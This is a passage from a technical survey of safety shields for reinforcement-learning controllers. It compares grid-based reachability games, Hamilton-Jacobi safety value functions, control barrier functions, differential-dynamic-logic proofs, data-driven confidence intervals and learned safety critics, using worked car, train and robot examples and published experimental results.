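A continuous version of the car shows how these methods differ. The car is 20 m from a wall and moves at 10 m/s. It can brake at up to 5 m/s², and it chooses a new acceleration once a second. Full braking from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, which is 10 m at 10 m/s. If the car holds its speed for one second, it has 10 m left, exactly enough to stop. If it speeds up at all, it can no longer stop in time. The largest permitted set in this state therefore contains every acceleration from −5 to 0 m/s².

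### Dividing the space into cells

One approach is to divide the continuous space into finitely many cells and run the backward algorithm on them. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) does this for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. In its main example, a player has to keep a ball bouncing. The state is the ball's height and velocity. The ball loses between 3% and 15% of its speed at each bounce. Every 0.1 seconds, the player either hits the ball or does nothing, and a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 m up. The player fails if the ball almost comes to rest on the ground.

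The method has three steps:

1. Divide the space into square cells of equal size.
2. For each cell and action, find every cell that the system can reach in one period from any state in the starting cell.
3. Run the backward algorithm on the resulting game, in which the environment chooses among the reachable cells.

Brorholt and colleagues prove that if the resulting controller is safe in this game, it is also safe for the original system, because the game includes every transition that system can make.

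All states in a cell share one permitted set, which must be safe for the worst of them. Suppose the car's cell covers distances from 20 to 21 m and speeds from 10 to 11 m/s. A car at 20 m and 11 m/s has to brake at 1.2 m/s² or more, so the shield requires at least that much braking from every car in the cell, including one at 10 m/s that could safely hold its speed. The actual requirement is stricter, because every state in the next cell must also be safe. Halving the width of the cells in both dimensions reduces the 1.2 m/s² figure to 0.6 but quadruples the number of cells. In k dimensions, the number grows by a factor of 2ᵏ.

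Finding the reachable cells is the hardest step, and for general hybrid systems no algorithm can always do it exactly. The tool JuliaReach instead computes a set that is certain to contain all of them, so the guarantee still holds. For the ball, with 3.6 million cells, this took 41 hours. A coarser setting took about 24 hours, but it included so many extra cells that the ball's starting state was classed as unsafe.

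Brorholt and colleagues therefore use simulations instead, starting them from evenly spaced points in each cell, such as a 4 × 4 grid. They count a cell as reachable if at least one simulation ends there. This took 19 minutes for the same 3.6 million cells, about 130 times faster than JuliaReach.

However, simulations can miss a transition, so Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot give a hard guarantee and instead test the finished shield. They used an agent that chose actions at random, because a trained agent might rarely propose anything unsafe. They found an unsafe run with larger cells and only a 2 × 2 grid of starting points, but none in a million episodes with a 4 × 4 grid. The latter result gives 99% confidence that this agent fails in fewer than about five episodes per million.

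This result applies only to the agent tested. Suppose the shield wrongly permits the player to skip a hit in one rarely visited cell. A random agent may almost never reach that cell, but an agent rewarded for hitting less often may learn to return to it repeatedly. A shield built from simulations therefore lacks the main advantage of a proof, which is that it covers every compliant policy.

The method also produced shields for a cruise control, a voltage converter and an oil pump, with up to 7 million cells. The slowest computation took more than five hours. For the converter with the largest cells, simulating from two starting points per dimension produced a shield. Simulating from three or four revealed more transitions, so the algorithm classed the starting state as unsafe and produced no shield. Using smaller cells solved this problem.

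### Safety value functions

Reachability analysis assigns each state x a safety value V(x). Let l(x) be the signed distance from x to the set of failure states, negative inside the set. V(x) is the smallest l that the system reaches from x when the control input is chosen to make that minimum as large as possible and the disturbance is chosen to make it as small as possible. *From Space to Time* (2025) describes this as a game between the control input and the disturbance.

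If V(x) is at least 0, the controller can keep the system out of the failure states forever. These states form the largest safe set, so *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) calls V the least conservative certificate available. For a car with maximum braking b, V is the distance that would be left after full braking:

V = d − v²/(2b)

At 20 m and 10 m/s, V is 10 m. If a disturbance could weaken the brakes from 5 to 4 m/s², V would fall to 7.5 m.

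The permitted actions are those that keep V at or above 0 until the next choice. For acceleration a, V changes at the rate

dV/dt = −v(1 + a/b)

Full braking keeps V constant, while holding the speed at 10 m/s lowers V from 10 m to 0 in one second. The permitted accelerations are again −5 to 0 m/s², so no permitted actions are lost.

*On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) characterises the full set of safe actions for a controller that can react instantly. The only restriction is that V may not fall once it reaches 0. For a moving car, this gives the same rule as Aubin's regulation map.

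A real controller reacts with a delay. If V is 0.3 m and the car keeps moving at 10 m/s for a tenth of a second, V drops to −0.7 m and a crash is unavoidable. Borquez and colleagues observed a small effect of this kind in simulations of a rocket that must reach a landing pad within one second. Most of their filters left the rocket slightly outside the target, even though the time step was only half a millisecond.

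To compute V, a program usually stores its value at the points of a grid and works backwards in time, much as the backward algorithm does. With 100 points per dimension, the car's two dimensions need 10,000 values, while six dimensions need a trillion, or 4 terabytes at 4 bytes each. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) puts the practical limit at fewer than six dimensions, and *From Space to Time* puts it at five or six. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) described this exponential growth in the number of values as the main obstacle.

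The limit excludes many ordinary machines. Even a rocket that moves only in a vertical plane has a six-dimensional state, made up of two position coordinates, an angle and their rates of change. For such systems, researchers train neural networks to approximate V, as in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022), but the resulting safe set is an estimate.

### Control barrier functions

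A control barrier function makes it possible to do without a grid if an engineer can find a suitable formula. The engineer chooses a function h that is at least 0 on the intended safe set and negative outside it, then proves that the system can always keep h from falling too fast. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, consider systems of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

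where x is the state and u is the command. The function h qualifies if every state has at least one available command that satisfies

dh/dt = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

Here ∇h is the slope of h in each direction, and α is a positive number called the gain. The general definition allows other increasing functions in place of αh, but *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes that the linear form is common in practice. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses it too.

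The permitted set in state x contains all the commands that satisfy the inequality. If the system's commands satisfy it at every moment, h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−αt). This lower bound shrinks but never becomes negative for a system that starts in the safe set, so the system stays there.

For example, suppose a wall stands at 10 m and a vehicle is at x = 8 m. The controller sets the vehicle's speed u directly, so dx/dt = u. The natural choice for h is the distance to the wall, 10 − x, which changes at the rate −u. The inequality becomes

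−u ≥ −α(10 − x), or u ≤ α(10 − x)

With a gain of 0.5 per second, the vehicle may move towards the wall at up to 0.5 × 2 = 1 m/s and away from it at any speed. If a task policy proposes 3 m/s towards the wall, a filter that returns the nearest permitted command reduces the speed to 1 m/s.

The gain determines how much the controller permits:

| Gain (per second) | Highest speed at 8 m | Highest speed at 9 m | Distance left after 2 seconds at the highest permitted speeds, from 8 m |
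|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 1.64 m |
| 0.5 | 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.74 m |
| 2 | 4 m/s | 2 m/s | 0.04 m |

If the controller could react instantly, any speed would be safe until the vehicle touched the wall, so every gain forbids some safe commands. A higher gain forbids fewer of them but leaves less time to react. With a gain of α, a vehicle that moves at the highest permitted speed for T seconds without an update covers αT times its initial distance to the wall, so it crashes if αT is greater than 1. The controller must therefore update the speed at least every half second with a gain of 2, or every two seconds with a gain of 0.5.

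Ames and colleagues prove that any controller that chooses from the permitted sets keeps the system safe under two conditions. The controller must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its command never changes too abruptly as the state changes, and the slope of h must not be zero on the boundary of the safe set. If a gust pushes the system slightly outside the set, the controller brings it back by satisfying the same inequality. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, that if some control law can keep the system in a bounded, closed set described by h, then h is a control barrier function on that set.

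In a simulation, a two-legged robot used barrier functions to walk across stepping stones. The barrier functions kept the swinging foot between two circular arcs so that it landed on the next stone. The robot has far too many joints for its safe set to be computed on a grid, but the condition on its foot is a short formula. Each step requires only a small optimisation because the inequality imposed by the barrier functions is linear in the command.

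The difficulty lies in finding h. If the vehicle's controller sets acceleration instead of speed, 10 − x no longer works directly, because its rate of change is −v and doesn't depend on the command. Ames and colleagues describe a remedy that applies the inequality twice. With a gain of 0.5 both times, a vehicle at distance d must start with v ≤ 0.5d, and its acceleration must satisfy

a ≤ 0.25d − v

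When the vehicle is 2 m from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, it must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more, which is easy. At 100 m and 50 m/s, it also meets the starting condition, but it must brake at 25 m/s² or more, which no ordinary car can do. The permitted set is then empty, so the formula is not a valid safety controller for this car.

One can account for the limits of the brakes by starting from an emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defining h(x) as the smallest margin the system would reach if it began the manoeuvre now. For the car, this gives d − v²/(2b), the same function as V. If the manoeuvre is not the best possible one, the safe set is smaller than W. If polynomials describe the system, a computer can also search for a polynomial h. Ames and colleagues note that researchers have done this for lane keeping and cruise control.

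Borquez and colleagues connect the two methods by using V as the barrier function. They prove that if V is differentiable, the permitted set is never empty and is safe for any gain. For the car at 20 m and 10 m/s, the inequality becomes a ≤ 5(α − 1), where α is the gain. A gain of 0.5 requires braking at 2.5 m/s² or more, and a gain of 1 lets the car hold its speed. A gain of 2 permits any acceleration up to 5 m/s², which is safe only if the controller updates its command much more often than once a second.

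A moderate gain can suit the task better than the highest one. In the rocket simulations, the total cost, which included the thrust used, was lowest with a gain of about 1. The filter used far more thrust when the gain was very low, and a very high gain raised the cost slightly because the filter corrected the rocket's course late.

### Rules proved in differential dynamic logic

An engineer can also write the safety controller as a short program and prove it safe with a theorem prover. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for such proofs. It can express both a controller's decisions and the differential equations that govern the machine. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, introduce it with a train that must stop before the end of its authorised track. At least once every T seconds, the train either brakes at rate b or accelerates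 at rate A. It may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b) ≤ d

where d is the distance to the end of the track. The first two terms are the distance that the train covers while accelerating for T seconds, and the third is the distance it then needs to stop. This nondeterministic program describes a permitted set rather than a policy.

The statement to prove has the form

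Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)\*] Safe

Ctrl is the controller program, Plant is the train's motion until the next decision, and the star means "repeated any number of times". The formula means that if the train starts in a state that satisfies Init, it satisfies Safe after any number of rounds. The proof uses the condition v²/(2b) ≤ d, which means the train can still stop in time. The engineer shows that it holds at the start, that it implies safety and that every round preserves it.

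The proof treats A, b and T as symbols, so it holds for any positive values of these parameters. A grid computation would have to be redone for a train with weaker brakes. If the controller may choose any acceleration, the same test applies with the chosen value in place of A. For the car, the test permits exactly the accelerations from −5 to 0 m/s².

An engineer can derive two programs from the proved controller. A monitor evaluates the test on the current state and the proposed action and returns true or false. A fallback policy supplies an action that passes the test, which for the train is braking. The engineer must also prove that there is always an action that passes, and this proof usually identifies the fallback.

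Feng and colleagues extend the method to models with unknown quantities, such as the slope of the track. The shield starts with worst-case bounds on these quantities and tightens them as measurements arrive, so it can permit more actions over time. The proof covers every value within the bounds and requires that a tighter bound never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. Because noisy measurements can produce a wrong bound, the system is guaranteed to stay safe with probability at least 1 − ε, where the designer sets ε in advance.

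They tested the shields on simulated agents, with ε set to 0.001 for the train on a hill and to one in ten million per episode for the other tasks. The fixed shield in the table keeps its initial bounds. The numbers are averages over repeated runs, and a higher return is better.

| Task | Return without a shield | Crashes without a shield (training / testing) | Return with the adaptive shield | Return with the fixed shield |
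|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a fixed hill | 8.3 | 110.7 / 1.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensors | 10.0 | 102.7 / 0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on regular tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 94.3 / 0.7 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 325.7 / 0.7 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 987.0 / 25.0 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Neither shield allowed any crashes. The simulated worlds satisfied the assumptions of the proofs, so this result is evidence that the implementation is correct, but it doesn't test whether the assumptions hold for real trains or aircraft. Permissiveness made a large difference to the returns. With the fixed shield, the robot never learned to cross the river, because the shield could not use what the robot found out about the bridge's position. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch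 on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

The shields added at most 15% to training time. The tasks required proofs of 32 statements in total. The theorem prover handled 27 of them automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in less than an hour. These proof times don't include the time needed to invent the controller and the condition it preserves.

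### How the methods compare

The table's second column gives the accelerations each method permits for the car at 20 m and 10 m/s. In that state, the largest permitted set runs from −5 to 0 m/s².

| Method | Permitted accelerations | What the proof covers | Main cost | Size of system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells and a game | −5 to −1.2 or lower, with cells of 1 m by 1 m/s | Every compliant policy, if the game includes all real transitions. With simulated transitions, there is no proof. | For the ball, 41 hours with guaranteed transitions and 19 minutes with simulated ones | A few dimensions |
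| Value function on a grid | −5 to 0 | Every compliant policy under bounded disturbances, apart from the grid's numerical error | Memory and time that grow exponentially with dimension | Up to about five or six dimensions |
| Control barrier function | −5 to −2.5 with a gain of 0.5, and −5 to 0 with a gain of 1 | Every compliant policy whose commands don't change too abruptly | Finding h, then a small optimisation at each step | Walking robots and other large systems, if someone can find h |
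| Differential dynamic logic | −5 to 0 | Every compliant policy, for all parameter values that the proof allows | Expert time, then evaluating a formula at each step | Any system whose dangers an expert can describe with a manageable set of equations |

The first two methods are mostly automatic but work only for small systems. The other two can handle larger systems because an expert supplies the formula. Feng and colleagues argue that fully automatic methods have to give up precision, generality or speed, and that a little human insight avoids this.

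The disadvantage of relying on an expert is that a safety proof doesn't show that the controller permits enough actions. A program that only lets the train brake would pass every safety proof. A value function gives the largest safe set by definition, so engineers can compute one for a small version of a system to see how much a hand-written rule forbids.

### From camera images to a proved rule

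All four methods assume that the controller knows the state. A robot with a camera has only an image, and nobody can write equations for how every pixel will change. Hunt and colleagues therefore proved a rule about the positions of objects and used an object detector to extract those positions from the image. The learning agent still receives the whole image, so it can pursue rewards that depend on objects the detector ignores.

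The monitor that receives these positions comes from a proof in differential dynamic logic that allows for small position errors. In the simplest example, the acceleration rule is the same as the train's, but with a margin ε subtracted from the distance to the obstacle. With a margin of 1 m, the car 20 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s can no longer hold its speed and must brake at about 0.4 m/s² or more.

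Hunt and colleagues proved that the rule is safe for the model, but they assumed that the detector's error stays within ε for every object in every image. The theorem establishes only that the positions reported by the detector are always safe, so the safety of the real positions depends on that assumption. If the detector were wrong by 3 m instead of 1 m, the car could brake at 0.4 m/s² for a second and need a total of 19 m to stop when it had only 17 m. A missed object would be worse, because the monitor checks only the objects on the list.

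Hunt and colleagues tested the detector in four visually simple simulated environments. They trained it on artificial images, made by pasting one picture of each object onto a background at random positions and angles. A standard learning algorithm took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions during training, depending on the environment, and took none in any environment when the monitor was added. With the monitor, the final reward was about the same in three environments and much higher in the fourth, a cruise-control task (967 compared with 529).

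These results show that the detector was accurate enough for the test images. They don't establish an error limit for new lighting, partly hidden objects or images altered to deceive it. Hunt and colleagues name defences against such altered images as the next step.

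## Sets estimated from data

The methods described so far start from a model that engineers write from physics or build in a simulator. When nobody knows the transition probabilities, a safety controller has to rely on records of what happened after each action. These records are finite, so the permitted sets can include unsafe actions or leave out safe ones.

A controller that permits an unsafe action can cause a failure, and one that forbids a safe action reduces the agent's reward. The second mistake tends to last, because the agent never takes the forbidden action and so never produces evidence that would correct the controller. If the agent takes a wrongly permitted action, it will sooner or later produce evidence that the action is unsafe.

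Brorholt and colleagues observed that, early in training, a shield that learns from data blocks harmless actions that the agent has hardly tried, as well as actions that the data have shown to be risky. In their example, the data show only that an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses 10% and permits it. More data would show whether the probability exceeds the limit, but the agent may never collect them if a robust shield blocks the action.

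### From counts to intervals

An action that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of producing no failures in 100 tries, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. An agent that sees no failures in 100 tries therefore can't conclude that the failure probability is 0, even though that is the obvious estimate.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore replace each estimated probability with a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range calculated from the counts. It contains the true probability with confidence of at least 1 − τ, where the designer chooses τ. For N trials without a failure, the lower end is 0. The upper end is the failure probability p at which a clean record would have a chance of only τ/2:

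(1 − p)^N = τ/2, so p = 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N)

At 95% confidence, τ/2 is 0.025. The upper bound is 1 − 0.025^(1/100), or about 3.6%, after 100 trials, and about 0.04% after 10,000.

A shield depends on many transition probabilities, and its guarantee requires all the intervals to be correct at once. If each interval is wrong with probability at most τ, the chance that at least one of ψ intervals is wrong is at most ψτ. With 1,000 transitions, an overall confidence of 95% therefore requires τ = 0.00005. The bounds become less than three times as wide:

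| Trials without a failure | Upper bound for a single transition | Upper bound when 1,000 transitions share the 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% | 10.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 1.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.11% |

The shield then applies the risk-budget rule described earlier, using the worst transition probabilities that fit the intervals. Suppose a task requires the action ten times, and the accepted risk is 10%. After 100 clean trials, and ignoring all other transitions, the worst-case risk is 1 − 0.964¹⁰, or about 31%, so the shield cannot allow all ten uses. After 10,000 clean trials, the worst-case risk is below 0.4%, so the shield can allow them all.

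This guarantee holds with a stated confidence level. If all the intervals contain the true probabilities, every compliant policy respects the risk limit during and after training. The confidence level and the risk limit are separate, and each allows some chance of failure. With 95% confidence and a 5% limit, an episode's overall probability of failure could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75%.

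Data alone cannot justify absolute safety. Even if a transition never occurs in any trial, the upper bound on its probability stays above 0, so the trials cannot prove that it is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible and estimates only their probabilities, or that the designer knows a minimum probability that every possible transition must have. If this minimum is 1% and an action leads to the same state 368 times in a row, the lower bound on the probability of reaching that state exceeds 99%. Any other transition would have a probability below 1%, so the shield can rule it out with 95% confidence.

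### What point estimates miss

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields on two versions each of three simulated environments:

- In media streaming, the agent keeps a buffer from running empty but may use a fast download only 50 times in 100 steps. The other version replaces this count with a danger level that changes at random.
- In a 15 × 15 grid with bombs, the agent slips in 10% of its moves outside certain safe cells. In the other version, it may step on a bomb but must then reach a medic within ten steps.
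- In Pacman, the agent collects coins while a ghost moves partly at random. The other version makes the agent's own moves slippery.

The accepted probability of breaking the safety requirement ranged from 1% to 50%. The shields used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state, with an overall confidence of 95%.

Shields built on point estimates often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes, although their agents earned high rewards. The interval-based shields met the requirement in the tests but were cautious when data were scarce. In slippery Pacman, the smallest samples left such wide intervals that no shield could meet the requirement. With more samples, rewards came close to those earned with a shield built from the true probabilities.

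Each evaluation ran only 15 episodes. Even if none of them failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence, so the evidence that the shields respect a 5% limit comes mainly from the proof.

The method also requires many samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. The grid has 225 states and 5 actions, so 20,000 samples for each state-action pair would be 22.5 million transitions. A simulator can generate these without harm, but a physical robot would have to drive onto the bombs to collect them.

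### Separate data for growing and certifying a set

Estimating transition probabilities by counting also requires repeated visits to the same states, which almost never happen when states are continuous. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* therefore assumes that the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features of the state and action. The weights are unknown, but an observation in one state helps estimate the transition probabilities in other states with similar features.

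The method looks for a probabilistic version of a safe set, in which each state has some policy that keeps the system inside for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. It estimates this probability by working backwards from the last step. It then subtracts a confidence term from each estimate, and this term is larger where the data contain few similar states and actions. The method permits an action if the reduced estimate is still at least 1 − ε.

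To find the set, the method starts with all acceptable states and repeatedly removes those that do not pass, much like the backward algorithm. This search creates a statistical problem because it favours sets that look good by chance in the data. Suppose 1,000 actions each fail 5% of the time and an engineer tries each one 100 times. About six will show no failures, since 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006. If the engineer keeps those six and calculates their intervals from the same trials, the upper bound of 3.6% is too low for all of them. In 100 new trials, each has a 0.6% chance of showing no failures again.

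The remedy is to use one data set to grow a candidate set and another to certify it. The certification step holds the candidate fixed and checks whether each of its states passes on the new data. If they all do, we can conclude with the chosen confidence that the candidate is a valid probabilistic safe set. The certification data must come from independent runs with a data-collection policy fixed in advance, and the learner must not train on that data. If a candidate fails, certifying the next one requires fresh data.

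The guarantee is weaker than it may sound when an agent chooses freely from the permitted sets. For N = 1, every permitted action keeps the system in the set with probability at least 1 − ε, but the risk recurs at each step, so with ε = 1% the probability of staying inside for 100 steps could be as low as 37%. For larger N, an action is permitted if a suitable continuation exists, but the agent may abandon that continuation by choosing a different permitted action at the next step. The same weakness allows Heck and colleagues' repeated shortcuts.

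The experiment tested the method on a car that has to build momentum to climb a hill while staying within a set range of positions and speeds. Without a shield, 9 of 30 training runs stayed within the range for all 4,000 steps. With the shield, all 30 did for each of two learning algorithms. The number of runs that reached the goal rose with the shield from 23 to 28 for one algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 for the other.

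This safety result is empirical and not guaranteed by the theorem, because the experiment used a hand-tuned confidence term instead of the theorem's. Even 30 safe runs out of 30 are compatible with an unsafe rate of up to 12%.

### Safety critics

A safety critic is a learned function that scores how safe each action is in each state. The controller permits the actions whose scores are on the safe side of a threshold. An agent can learn the scores from experience, much as Q-learning learns the value of actions, so it needs neither a transition model nor a grid.

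Most critics use a discount factor because it gives the learning equation exactly one solution. But it also makes distant failures look harmless. If an action makes a crash certain 300 steps later and the discount factor is 0.99, its risk score is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so a controller that permits scores below 0.05 would allow the action.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, remove the discount factor and use only two scores. For a system in which each action has exactly one result, b(s, a) is 0 if action a is safe in state s and 1 if it is not. The correct scores satisfy

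b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) · min b(s′, a′), with the minimum over the next actions a′

Here s′ is the next state, and i(s) is 1 if s is a failure state and 0 otherwise. In words, an action is unsafe if the system has already failed or if every action in the next state is unsafe.

The right-hand side defines the binary Bellman operator, which takes one set of scores and returns another. A solution is a fixed point, a set of scores that the operator leaves unchanged. The operator can have several fixed points because it has no discount factor to bring different guesses closer together.

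For a car that can stay parked forever, the equation holds if parking is labeled safe at every step, because a safe action now requires some action to be safe at the next step, and parking is one. But the equation also holds if the scores label every action unsafe, including parking. Scoring everything as unsafe is always a fixed point, and it produces a controller that permits nothing.

Castellano and colleagues prove that every other fixed point describes a safe set, made up of the states with at least one action scored 0. None of these states is a failure, and any policy that takes only actions scored 0 never leaves the set. The set must also be unreachable from any state outside it.

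Suppose a robot can stay in either of two harmless rooms, and a one-way door leads from the left room to the right. There are three fixed points:

| States with a safe action | Is it a fixed point? |
|---|---|
| Both rooms | Yes. This is the largest safe set. |
| Left room only | Yes. The robot may stay but may not use the door. |
| Right room only | No. The door leads from the left room to a safe state, so the left room must be safe too. |
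| Neither room | Yes. The controller permits nothing. |

An exact fixed point can forbid safe actions but never permit unsafe ones. The backward algorithm reaches the largest fixed point because it starts from all the non-failure states. A learner that starts with some states wrongly labelled unsafe may settle on a smaller one.

Castellano and colleagues give a neural network examples known to be safe, so that it doesn't label everything unsafe. The agent collects data by choosing at random among the actions that the network currently labels safe. The program uses the equation to label the recorded transitions and trains the network until it reproduces every label. Training changes the network, so the program recalculates the labels and trains again, until the network matches the recalculated labels.

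In tests on a pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, with five possible torques, the method had fewer failures over five training runs than a critic with a discount factor of 0.9999. After training, its safety rate was almost perfect. The discounted critic matched this rate only with strict thresholds, which left the agent fewer actions to choose from.

The theorem's guarantee is absolute, but it applies only to an exact fixed point over the whole state space. The trained network satisfied the equation only on the transitions in its training data, so its safety on the pendulum was observed in tests, not guaranteed by the theorem.

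### Which policy the critic should score

A critic's score also depends on the policy that acts afterward. Recovery RL, an earlier method, scores an action by the risk of continuing with the task policy and its safety override together. A harmless action can therefore get a high risk score if the task policy would take dangerous actions later.

*RECREG* instead scores an action by the risk of taking it once and then handing control to the backup policy. The controller permits the action if this risk is below a limit for the current step. If the step limits add up to at most ε, and the backup policy is safe enough from the start, the total risk stays within ε. As the backup policy improves during training, it can recover from more states, so the controller permits more actions.

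*RECREG* also changes how the task policy learns from a refused action. Recovery RL records the refused action as if the agent had carried it out, while *RECREG* gives it a value of zero. Rewards in this method are never negative, so zero is the lowest possible value, and a refused action cannot keep a high value from an earlier time when the controller wrongly allowed it.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what the designer knows:

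- With a known transition model, the risk limit holds from the first training step.
- With a learned model, it holds with stated confidence once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough.
- Without a model, the critic becomes correct only in the limit of unlimited experience.
- With neural networks in place of tables, safety is only an observation from tests.

"Often enough" can mean an impractical number of trials. The required number of visits to each state-action pair grows in proportion to

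(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ)

where H is the number of steps within which danger must show itself, ε′ is the error allowed in the estimated risk, and δ is the accepted chance that the check is wrong. With H = 10, ε′ = 0.01, 100 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 900 million, before a constant factor that the formula leaves out. In practice, a designer will use the learned model long before the theorem applies.

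With a known model, *RECREG* earned more than ProbShield, an earlier method that divides a risk budget among the possible next states:

| Task | Required safety | *RECREG*: return, safety | ProbShield: return, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | −21.4, 95.1% | −26.0, 99.0% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 1.00, 100% | 0.93, 97.8% |
| Grid with bombs | 99% | 26.3, 99.7% | 19.0, 98.5% |
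| Small Pacman | 99% | 0.995, 99.7% | 0.966, 99.3% |

Two of the measured safety levels are slightly below the requirement, but the shortfall is about the size of the tests' sampling error. ProbShield permits a wider range of policies in principle, but having to choose the budgets makes good policies harder to find.

The versions that had to learn about the environment also reached the required safety in almost all the table-based tasks, over ten training runs each. They fell short mainly in tasks with many states, where the agent explored less thoroughly. In the Atari game Seaquest, the neural-network version received more reward than the competing methods and kept violations low.

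### Shields that change during training

Brorholt and colleagues let the shield and the task policy learn from the same experience. The designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. As the agent trains, a program counts transitions and recalculates the intervals and the shield after every 1,000 episodes. The standard version permits an action if, in the worst case, the agent can still stay safe for 100 steps with at least 95% probability.

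To correct wrongly forbidden actions, the agent ignores the shield in 5% of its steps and picks at random from all the actions. Without this exception, the agent stopped exploring once the shield had accepted a single route, and it missed better routes in two of the five test environments. However, because of the exception, the shield cannot guarantee safety during training.

The tests covered 21 configurations with 100 training runs each. In the gravity environment, where the agent visits checkpoints near a body that pulls it in, the final policies compared as follows:

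| Shield | Reward | Episodes with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 99.2% |
| Learned during training | 8.3 | 3.9% |
| Calculated from the true probabilities | 19.9 | 4.5% |

The learned shield was about as safe as the one with perfect information but earned less than half the reward. Most of the lost reward is therefore due to the learned shield forbidding actions that a better-informed shield would allow, not to the safety requirement.

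In the other four environments, policies with the learned shield failed in 0% to 8.3% of episodes. The highest rate was in an environment where one aircraft must avoid another, even though the shield used worst-case estimates. The agent first found an imperfect route and flew it often. This narrowed the intervals for that route, so its worst-case estimates made it look safer than routes the agent had hardly tried, and the shield then kept the agent on it. Forbidding safe actions can therefore cause failures by blocking a safer alternative.

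Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. In the gravity environment, updating every 250 episodes gave a reward of −2.3 and no failures, while updating every 2,000 gave a reward of 12.9 and failures in 8.2% of episodes. In another environment, where an ant must get past a predator, more frequent updates reduced both reward and safety.

How far ahead the shield looked had a larger effect. One environment offers a safe road and a more rewarding but riskier one, each 100 steps long. Shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes failed. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead, the agent took the safe road and never failed.

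All these results are observations from tests. One of the three estimation methods produces intervals with stated confidence, but it needs more data, and the standard version used a faster method without that guarantee.

A walking robot has a continuous state, so its transitions can't be counted. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train several neural networks to predict the next state and treat disagreement among the predictions as a sign of missing data. They then train a safety filter entirely inside this learned model to avoid both failures and regions where the predictions disagree too much. As the task policy collects real data, the networks' predictions agree in more places, and the next filter can permit more actions.

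The filter describes its permitted set by a single boundary through the space of actions. For a motor with commands from −1 to 1, it outputs a nonzero number u between −1 and 1. The sign of u determines which side of the boundary is permitted, and its size determines how much of the range is forbidden. For u = 0.75, the motor may use any command of at least 0.5, and for u = −0.25, any command of at most 0.5. If the task policy proposes a forbidden command, the filter returns the nearest permitted one. Training rewards the filter for staying in safe, well-understood states and penalises large values of u, so that it forbids no more than necessary.

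Eisele and colleagues compared the method with three others on two simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart while moving to a goal, and controlling a walking robot with 17 state variables and 6 motor commands. After every method had received the same amount of initial data, theirs had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the others, and no more than one in any run on the cart task.

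It also earned the highest return of the safety methods on the cart and about the same as the best of them on the walker. A method without a safety mechanism earned more on both tasks. Without the penalty on large values of u, the filter still prevented failures on the cart, but the return fell because it forbade too much.

These test results again come without a guarantee, because the networks can agree on a wrong prediction. The walker's return also stopped improving early in training. Eisele and colleagues suggest that the region the model had learned grew too slowly in 17 dimensions, so the filter forbade movements that the robot had never had a chance to try.

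## Training experiments: masking, replacing and projecting actions

In the long run, a filter that uses the largest safe set doesn't lower the best return a safe learner can reach. But training runs are finite, and how good the policy is when training ends depends on whether the designer masks, replaces or projects actions. These methods give the learner different information about the permitted sets.

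### One step of training

A step of training has five parts:

1. The learner receives the state s. With masking, it also receives the permitted set C(s).
2. The learner chooses an action a. With masking, it can choose only from C(s).
3. With replacement or projection, a filter checks a. If a is not permitted, the filter substitutes a permitted action b.
4. The environment carries out the action and returns a reward and the next state.
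5. A program records the step, and the learner uses the record to adjust its policy.

With masking, the environment always carries out the action the learner chose, so it is clear which action to record and there is nothing to penalise. But the learning algorithm has to accept a list of permitted actions. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) point out that a filter works with any algorithm but can bias learning when it changes an action.

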